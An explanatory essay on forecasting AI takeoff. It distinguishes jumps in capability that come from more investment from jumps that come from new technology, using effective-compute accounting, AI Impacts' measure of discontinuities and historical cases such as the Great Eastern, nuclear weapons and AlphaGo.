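# Jumps in Investment and Jumps in Technology in AI Takeoff Forecasts

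## What counts as a jump in progress and where one can come from

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether its abilities could jump ahead of their past trend, and whether the jump would come from more money or from a better method. Similarly, a bakery whose output has grown by a few loaves a year can triple it within a week if the owner buys two more ovens or finds a way to bake each batch in a third of the time.

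In an online exchange, the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished jumps in investment from jumps in technology. The distinction matters because outsiders can estimate how much more anyone could spend on AI, but nobody can list the discoveries researchers have yet to make. If jumps in AI progress come mainly from jumps in spending, a forecaster who knows the budgets can roughly estimate how sudden progress could be.

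Most of these forecasts concern *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, though writers define its endpoints differently. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it runs from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson (2023) uses an earlier starting point in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and ends at 100%. He thinks the larger disagreement is about that earlier period.

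A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Davidson's simulation gives a median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% automation, and a tenth of the runs that reach full automation by 2100 cover that distance in about ten months or less. Yet no ability in the model appears all at once. Software and hardware improve at an accelerating rate as AI takes over more of the research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same point about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI: each step would be only a little faster than the last, so there would strictly be no discontinuity, although a steep enough curve would look much like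 one to people living through it. A discontinuity can also occur without sustained fast progress, as when a field leaps ahead by decades' worth of progress at once and then returns to its old, slow pace.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts is a research group that studies other technologies for clues to how AI may develop. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a *discontinuity* as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation". The group measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived.

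Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since only five years have passed, the machine represents a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. It adds "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real break from it. When the data are sparse or noisy, a point off the trend line is unsurprising.

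AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that if a field stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, there is no discontinuity, because subtracting the century that passed from the century's worth of progress leaves zero.

Much of this depends on judgement. The researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly show something else, and prefer the exponential when in doubt. They calculate the past rate from the first and last points of whichever stretch they take to be the current trend. After two jumps in a row, they usually accept that the field has entered a faster period and measure later points against the new rate. The choice of curve can determine whether a change counts as a discontinuity. For example, the tonnage of Royal Navy warships shows eleven discontinuities that disappear under a steeper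 (hyperbolic) extrapolation.

The choice of metric can also produce a jump. A new cotton gin might change the pounds of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries, and it could cause a jump in one of these while barely changing another. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a page from the AI Alignment Forum, describes a student with years of practice in physics who takes up abstract algebra and learns it much faster than a typical beginner. The student's progress shows a sharp discontinuity in algebra skill but none in physics skill. If the student had started with algebra, there would have been no jump in algebra skill either.

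In a footnote, AI Impacts describes what is in effect a jump caused by money alone. The world's stock of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns might rise suddenly if a rich person took an interest in them. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, partly because the underlying technology has not changed and partly because the number of unicorns would not have jumped if anyone had cared about it before. The second reason also applies to AI, because a newcomer's fortune makes a large proportional difference only where few people were already spending.

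A *resource discontinuity* is a jump in progress that follows from a sudden increase in money, computing power, data or people, while each unit yields as much as before, as when a bakery doubles its ovens and bakes twice as much bread. A *technical discontinuity* is a jump that follows from a new method or discovery that yields more from the same resources.

### From money to effective compute

For AI models one can write the two causes down as factors in a product. A model's *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that its developer carries out to train it, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends on the budget and on the price:

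training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Ten million dollars, at 10^17 operations to the dollar, pay for 10^24 operations.

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how much capability a method gets out of a given amount of compute. In practice researchers turn this round and ask, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) does, what compute budget a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that gets the same test score with half the operations is twice as efficient. Multiplying the two gives *effective compute*:

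effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Davidson multiplies three factors (software, operations per dollar, and dollars) and notes that their growth rates therefore add. For example, he supposes that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, ask how much more compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold over that period, and later image classifiers needed about 25 times less compute for the same accuracy. Multiplied together, these gains make a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add, compute supplied about 80% of that increase and efficiency 20%. Hernandez and Brown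 suspect that 25 is too low, because they could only measure savings on tasks that models could already do, and the methods that first made those tasks possible may have saved far more.

In this accounting, a resource discontinuity is a jump in training compute, and a technical discontinuity is a jump in algorithmic efficiency. The classification depends on whose technology is under discussion. A breakthrough in chip design is a technical advance for the chip industry, but it gives an AI developer more operations per dollar, so here it counts as a resource gain. This is also why dollar costs alone are a poor guide to which kind of jump occurred. Hernandez and Brown report a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60. That 184-fold drop reflects better algorithms as well as better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the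 hardware.

Effective compute says nothing yet about how good the model will be. For that, forecasters use a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no amount of training would remove. Researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the compute budget limits how large N × D can be.

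To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with an "effective" size and an "effective" amount of data, which grow by a constant percentage each year even if the real quantities don't change. A billion parameters in a recent model are then equivalent to several billion in an older one. Multiplying the gain in effective size by the gain in effective data gives the gain in effective compute.

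### Where data and talent enter

Improvements in data can come from investment or from technology. Collecting ten times as much text increases a resource, while learning to filter the same text better is a new method. Better filtering achieves the same result with less compute, so it is usually counted as algorithmic efficiency.

That entry may be very large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better models with the gains from better data. For the model, they replaced the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with that of the much later OLMo-2. For the data, they replaced a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens (word fragments), taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with a far larger 2025 collection whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful text. Better data accounted for most of the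 progress, although Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. The research institute Epoch AI likewise suggests, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer, since better data could account for most of it. Davidson has no separate entry for data.

Researchers are harder to classify as investment or technology, because they are a resource that produces methods. Suppose a company triples its research staff but keeps its training compute constant, and its algorithmic efficiency later begins to improve faster. This would be recorded as a technical advance, even though higher spending on staff caused it.

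The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Hernandez and Brown quote, treat long-run growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher has fallen while the overall pace has held. Davidson builds his model on the same principle, with research spending producing better software at diminishing returns. Hernandez and Brown think the roughly fivefold rise in AI investment between 2012 and 2018 probably helped sustain algorithmic progress. If so, part of the 25-fold efficiency gain they report came from increased investment.

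The phrase "with the returns to them unchanged" helps classify jumps that come from talent. If a surge of hiring produces new methods at about the rate expected from that many people, the jump is a resource discontinuity, even though it shows up as efficiency. It is a technical discontinuity if the same staff discover something worth many years of their usual output. Usual output can be hard to estimate in a real case, so talent will probably remain the hardest input to classify.

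### What a hundredfold jump is worth

AI Impacts' measure turns into a short formula when the earlier trend is exponential. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has multiplied by g^t. Setting that equal to the size of the jump and solving for t gives the number of years the old trend would have needed, and subtracting the time that actually passed gives the lead:

years ahead = ln(size of jump) / ln(yearly growth factor before it) − years elapsed

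Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 times the compute of the previous record, almost immediately after that record was set. If compute had been doubling every two years, it was growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, so the new model is about 13 years ahead of trend (ln 100 / ln 1.41 = 4.61 / 0.35). If compute had been growing fivefold a year, the same model is 2.9 years ahead.

| Growth before the jump | Years ahead after a hundredfold jump | Jump needed to be ten years ahead |
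|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 13.3 | 32-fold |
| Fivefold a year | 2.9 | about 10 million-fold |
| Tenfold a year | 2.0 | 10 billion-fold |
| Fifteenfold a year (compute fivefold, efficiency threefold) | 1.7 | about 580 billion-fold |

The last row concerns effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, so a hundredfold jump in spending equals only 1.7 years of that growth. The jump is the same size, but the old trend would have reached that point sooner because methods were also improving.

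The threefold figure is close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues, who examined over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, so efficiency might have grown anywhere from 1.8-fold to more than fivefold a year. This uncertainty changes the result little, since the hundredfold jump is worth between 1.4 and 2.1 years over that whole range.

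The right-hand column helps explain the debate over AI. In a field that doubles every two years, a single buyer with 32 times the usual budget produces what AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. In a field that already grows fivefold a year, the buyer would need ten million times the usual budget. Fast growth therefore makes discontinuities rare by this measure, without making change any less disruptive. Two years of progress arriving in a week would be too small a jump for AI Impacts to list, but it might still shock everyone affected.

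These are years of effective compute. Treating them as years of capability assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in effective compute raises capability by the same amount, so steady exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in capability, and the lead is the same on either metric.

Scaling laws give the assumption some support. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and found that the removable part of the loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the remaining removable loss, and a hundredfold increase about 35%, from any starting point. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and it is less certain that useful skills improve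 at a matching rate. Davidson uses a similar scale in guessing that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. A hundredfold jump at the start of that range would cover half the distance. However, he considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible, so the same jump might cover the whole distance or only a quarter of it.

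### Two questions for any particular case

When a leap has happened, two questions help to find its cause:

1. Would the older method, given the new resources, have reached the new result?
2. Would the new method, on the old resources, have reached it?

A jump is a resource discontinuity if the older method would have achieved it with the new budget and the new method would have failed on the old budget. It is a technical discontinuity if the new method would have succeeded on the old budget and the older method would have failed on any affordable budget. Sometimes either change alone would have been enough. In the mixed case, neither would have been enough alone.

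*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old software on new hardware with new software on old hardware, using programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The researchers ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, and solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and 1.5 gigabytes. Every solver had 900 seconds per problem. Ho and colleagues report that the two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better programming had improved performance about as much as two decades of better machines. The researchers had picked problems that were neither hopeless for the old solvers and machines nor too easy to be interesting, and they warn that no such comparison can be complete.

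Anyone can train a new kind of AI model on a small budget. Hernandez and Brown did so with image classifiers and found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012, with 44 times less compute. (The figure would have been 30 if AlexNet's training had stopped a little earlier, at almost the same accuracy.) Nobody will pay to train an old kind of model with today's largest budget, so researchers extrapolate the old method's scaling law to estimate how much compute it would have needed to match newer models.

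The answer depends on how much help the old method is allowed. Hernandez and Brown permit more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". Davidson allows more. When he supposes that a given amount of compute could have trained human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, he gives the experts of that year roughly two to five years to experiment with the extra compute. A jump that counts as technical under Hernandez and Brown's rule may therefore count as a resource discontinuity under his.

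Mixed cases are more than a minor problem because a better method often saves a different fraction of compute at different scales. In *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical example of an innovation that halves the cost of training a small model but cuts the cost of training an enormous one tenfold. They still use effective compute because they consider it a useful enough simplification. They also note that new methods may do more to make existing abilities cheaper than to create new ones, and that effective compute does not distinguish between these effects.

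Gundlach and colleagues define the *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method over an old one as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f equals 10 everywhere, for example, the new method always needs a tenth of the compute. The two factors in the accounting are independent when f is constant like this, but not when f rises with C.

They measured f for the change from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, to the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gain from even an early transformer recipe is about 350-fold. Whether the new method would have worked on the old resources therefore has no single answer here, because it was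 a decent improvement on a small budget and a far larger one on a huge budget.

Together with a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, this one change accounts for 88% (in logarithms) of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023. Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from the growth of compute, because a few old ideas yield larger gains at larger budgets. Even the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. The same series of growing transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM and nothing relative to a plainer transformer. These results call for some caution because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from there, and few people have tried hard to make LSTMs scale well. Gundlach and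 colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, below the threefold in the table above. With that figure, the hundredfold jump would be worth 2.0 years.

A jump can also come from how progress is measured. A *threshold effect* occurs when a smoothly improving quantity passes the level at which a metric starts to count it. Shipbuilders may extend the range of their boats by a few per cent a year, but the number of islands within reach stays at zero until the boats can reach the nearest one. Similarly, a model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 80% of the time gets the whole calculation right 11% of the time, and at 95% per step it does so 60% of the time. The two questions mislead in such cases because the whole jump is attributed to whichever small change came last, such as a slightly larger budget or a slightly better method. It is safer to check first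 whether a finer metric for the same systems, such as the range of the boats in kilometres, also departed from its trend.

AI Impacts doubts that thresholds cause many jumps in the things people care about most. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. Bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. The group calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. If the argument holds, a threshold that people foresee tends to attract money in advance, so the jump in the technical metric is at least partly a resource discontinuity.

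## Large jumps in the history of technology, sorted by cause

Starting in 2015, AI Impacts collected cases in which a technology seemed to have jumped ahead of its past trend. It gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering readers a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. It then looked for historical data, often without success, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to deaths from syphilis. It left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

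*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten "large" and "robust" jumps, meaning events that each put at least one metric a century or more ahead of a clear earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends studied (32%) contained at least one. Counting every departure of ten years or more, however unclear the earlier trend, raises the totals to 63 events and 20 trends.

The 32% is at best an upper bound for technology in general, since people had suggested these trends because they seemed to jump. The chance of a jump in any one year was about 0.1% per trend, but jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend. Grace expects the data to contain errors but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

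The jumps were also concentrated in trends that measured what the group calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but not the main point of the product. The sixteen trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each (including the less robust ones), compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Perhaps few people had tried to maximise these features, though Grace lists whether jumps are rarer where people already put in more effort as an open question.

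The table sorts the ten events using the two questions from the previous section: how well the old method would have done with the new budget, and how well the new method would have done with the old budget. AI Impacts estimated the sizes of the jumps but did not sort the events this way, and several of the placements are uncertain.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
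| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unclear |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Spending |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Threshold effect |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Threshold effect |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unclear, perhaps spending |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Threshold effect |
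| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 | Unclear |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | Discovery and spending |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Threshold effect |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Discovery |

### A ship, a ceramic and a bomb

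The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) attributes the jump to "some combination of technological innovation and poor financial decisions". The innovations included a double iron hull, which no other ship would have for decades, and internal walls that divided the ship into watertight compartments. Wood would not have been strong enough for a ship 692 feet long. Two British wooden frigates of 1858 suffered from the strain of being 335 feet long.

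But iron ships already existed, and the jump came mainly from a decision to spend more. The largest ship in the world three years earlier, the *Persia*, had an iron hull and was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. A shipbuilder in 1855 with several times the *Persia*'s budget could probably have built something far larger, though perhaps not quite as large as Brunel's ship. Better hull design without a larger budget is much less likely to have produced such a ship, because it would not have supplied five ships' worth of iron for the price of one.

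It was a bad decision commercially. The owners never filled the cargo holds, and the first voyage to America brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 they had expected. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, suggests that the ship may show that one person can cause a sizeable jump by exploring or by disregarding economic incentives. He also warns that someone had pointed the case out to him because it was surprising, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

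Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists took the leading theory to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers who had turned from metal alloys to oxides found a ceramic that superconducted at about that limit. A related ceramic, YBCO, reached 93 kelvin the following year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* measures the jump from a previous record of 35 kelvin, a gain of 58 kelvin, or about 140 years of progress at the old rate.

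More money for research on alloys would probably not have produced this result, because physicists thought they were already near the limit. The new material seems to have needed no unusual budget. In Grace's account, the rush of related discoveries came after the first ceramic. That rush may have led to YBCO being discovered sooner, but the discovery of the first ceramic had started the rush. YBCO is therefore the clearest technical discontinuity of the ten.

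Nuclear weapons needed both a discovery and a great deal of money. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. No budget could have achieved this with chemical explosives, because buying more TNT doesn't make each kilogram stronger. But the physics would not have been enough on an ordinary research budget. The Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and about 90% of that went on building factories and producing the fissile material.

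Physics probably determined the size of the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) notes that nuclear fuels typically store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. She adds that inventors could not have started with a feeble bomb and gradually improved it, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that very small nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett, for example, had the force of only about ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that such a weapon may still be very powerful for its weight, and that the important question is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in the 1940s.

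The Manhattan Project's spending may have mostly sped up the bomb's development. Enriching uranium by several methods in parallel accounted for around half of the project's cost, and other countries later built their bombs for much less. The spending also came after the discovery. Physicists mostly began to think a bomb was plausible in about 1939, and within a few years the United States had committed roughly 1% of a year's national output to building one.

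### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten events concern the speed of sending something or someone across the Atlantic. Aircraft, cables and missiles did not count towards these records until they could cover the whole distance.

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best passenger liner. This jump happened because aeroplanes could finally fly far enough, not because they had suddenly become fast. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the record-holding liners did not average until 1909. If it could have kept up that speed across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes then grew steadily faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the 1,600 or so miles. Airspeed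 records support this explanation, since AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in them between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956.

The intercontinental ballistic missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so it must travel very fast to go far. Grace calculates that even the shortest transatlantic path requires about 7,000 knots. The previous record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic was 288 knots, which a propeller aircraft set in 1945. The first ballistic missile able to make the crossing was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin, even if rockets had improved smoothly. Grace thinks someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump.

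This classification is less certain than the aeroplane's, because rockets themselves may not have improved smoothly. In 1942 the German V-2 rocket set an altitude record 120 years ahead of the trend, although AI Impacts does not consider that jump robust.

The two telegraph cables also fit the pattern. Telegraphs already worked on land, while messages across the Atlantic still took over a week by ship. The 1858 cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, a ship would still have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. AI Impacts also examined the amount of information people could send multiplied by the distance they could send it. It found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, so neither cable was a large departure from the trend on this broader measure.

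Money still mattered in these cases, mainly because it affected when someone crossed the threshold. No amount would have made a steamship as fast as a cable or a plane. The 1858 cable failed after about a month. Its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough capital for another attempt until 1864, and the second working cable followed in 1866. Grace suspects that Field's persistence brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years but made little difference to the size of either jump. The *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for the first transatlantic flight, and wartime orders paid for the bomber.

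### Three events that are hard to place

The George Washington Bridge in New York nearly doubled the record for the longest span. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on an unconfirmed theory that a long deck needs less stiffening in proportion to its length, because its own weight counteracts movement. The deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, while the usual ratio was 60. The jump looks like the result of a new method, but the builders also had an unusually good reason to spend, because the bridge links New York City with New Jersey and was still the world's busiest for motor vehicles in 2016. Separating the two causes would require knowing what a bridge of the older design would have cost at that length and whether anyone would have paid for it.

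The Paris Gun was a German weapon of the First World War that shelled Paris from about 75 miles away, with shells that rose to about 42 kilometres. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace is not sure why it reached so much higher than earlier weapons. She suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody wanted one until the German army decided to frighten Parisians. If so, existing methods would have been enough, and the jump came from a decision to prioritise range over accuracy and firepower. This is difficult to confirm because the German army never handed over a complete gun, as the Treaty of Versailles required it to do.

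The Pyramid of Djoser is 62.5 metres tall. Before it, the tallest structures had taken about seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen. It is thought to be the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt, which suggests both new building methods and a ruler who commanded a lot of labour. There is too little evidence from earlier periods to tell which of these had been missing.

### Two ways a jump can vanish

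Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram, but possibly no jump at all in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates what it cost to produce the same energy as a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
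| One more early nuclear bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, with development costs | $111,000 |

The evidence is weak. The cost figures for conventional explosives cover only the material, while those for nuclear bombs include much more, which biases the comparison somewhat against nuclear bombs. Still, nuclear bombs do not appear to have suddenly made explosive power much cheaper.

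Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, makes an argument similar to the earlier one about guns and bullet speed. If projects become a little cheaper every year, people take up each one as soon as it is worthwhile, before it becomes a great bargain. On this model, a new technology can suddenly be much better only if it is also much more expensive.

A resource discontinuity by definition leaves the returns to spending unchanged, so a forecaster who tracks only performance per dollar will see no sign of the jump, however large it is. To anticipate it, she needs to know whether anyone is able and willing to spend far more than the previous record-holder did.

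However, a flat cost per unit does not prove that money caused a jump. Nuclear weapons may have been no cheaper than TNT for the same blast, but they would have been impossible without the new physics. Grace also doubts that her model fits them, because nobody had earlier considered a bomb and rejected it as too expensive. Even physicists had generally thought it impossible until a few years before. The result also depends on which costs are counted. One aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs required many aircraft and crews, so including the cost of delivery might show a jump in value for money.

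The *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks if one draws a different curve through the earlier ships. On an exponential trend the ship was 416 years early by tonnage and 407 by displacement (the weight of water that it pushes aside). There is no long record of the world's largest ships, so the group used the Royal Navy's. The hyperbola that makes the warships' own discontinuities disappear has this form:

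1 / tonnage³ = a × (1869 − year)

Here a is a constant. On this curve, tonnage doubles each time the number of years left until 1869 falls to an eighth of its previous value. With 232 years left, the next doubling takes about two centuries, and the one after that takes about 25 years. The predicted size goes to infinity as 1869 approaches, so the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, could be at most 11 years early. For displacement, the maximum is 13 years.

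The smaller figures are not necessarily more accurate. A forecast made from the hyperbola in 1858 would have been badly wrong about the next forty years, since ships did not become infinitely large and nobody built a longer one than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. Even so, the warships had been growing faster and faster, so 400 years looks like an overestimate. The ship was early on both readings, by a decade on one and by centuries on the other.

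### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere later tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by using a list that other people had made for a different purpose. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one (mostly on Wikipedia), and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies.

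His judgements were looser than AI Impacts' calculations, so he guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass the group's test for large and robust jumps. That leaves four technologies out of 50, which he rounded to about 10%. He also measured how long each technology took to make its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from when the technology began, if that was later. The average was 88 years, which gives a technology that jumps at some point roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives about a 0.1% chance per year of a big jump in a technology if you know nothing else about it.

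For AI he raised these numbers to a 30% chance of a large and robust jump at some point and, if there is to be one, a chance of perhaps 2% a year. One reason was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might already have been a discontinuity. He admitted that the adjustment was not principled and that more thought might change it substantially. He added that one might argue the figures apply only while humans do the research.

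A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group's 32% described cases that had already passed some preliminary checks, so it was sensible to apply it to Sempere's 12 big discontinuities, though it was perhaps a little low. The group had investigated seven technologies that Sempere considered plausible big jumps and found large, robust jumps in three of them. At that rate, about five of Sempere's 50 technologies would qualify instead of four.

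The researcher's other concern was that the rate might be too high, because some entries on the list were as broad as robotics while others were as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, any of which might jump, so the rate for a single technology should be considerably lower. AI may be one of these broad fields, but then many of its jumps could be harmless, such as a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrower ones. With only 50 technologies, that is weak evidence that breadth makes no difference.

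### How often spending was enough, and what came next

Spending alone clearly explains only one of AI Impacts' ten events, the *Great Eastern*. The Paris Gun may be a second, and the Pyramid of Djoser could be a third if its builders mainly had more labour than anyone before them. In his exchange with Shah, Kokotajlo recalled that several of the jumps in AI Impacts' investigation came from jumps in investment. This is true if one counts nuclear weapons and other cases where a surge of money was necessary but no amount of spending on the older method would have been enough. Sempere's sample adds radar, whose rapid progress during the Second World War he attributes to massive state funding. He did not sort the rest of his list by cause.

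Nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* for 41 years, and no ship exceeded its gross tonnage until 1901 or carried more passengers until 1913. Brunel's backers had paid for one very large ship, and their losses gave nobody a reason to order another. Progress in superconductors sped up after YBCO, when researchers had a whole family of materials to explore. The record temperature for superconductivity passed 130 kelvin within seven years of the first ceramic superconductor, and AI Impacts puts the new rate of progress at 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old one.

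The pyramids fit neither case neatly. Their builders more than doubled the height of Djoser's pyramid within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Across AI Impacts' dataset, though, jumps often coincided with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) similarly finds that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical use and that rapid improvement follows.

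In the LessWrong discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, commenters considered whether AI might resemble big ships and buildings more than lasers or nuclear weapons, because it would mostly consist of larger versions of existing things. One commenter thought this possible, since the height of buildings had hardly followed the underlying technology. That commenter still guessed that AI would be different, because the abilities people worry about are worth much more than a tall building, and developers are less likely to leave them unused.

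## Computer Go and the investment behind AlphaGo

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is the best-known candidate for a jump within AI. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before, and some experts had expected that to take another decade. Five months later a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

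In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that fast progress at Go was possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". If that is the whole explanation, AlphaGo resembles the *Great Eastern* in that others could have built it earlier if someone had paid for it. DeepMind published enough measurements to check this explanation.

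### One stone a year

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A much weaker player gets free moves at the start, so people often express a difference in strength as a number of stones. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In one contest against strong young players, the handicap that the best program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point it did not change for three years.

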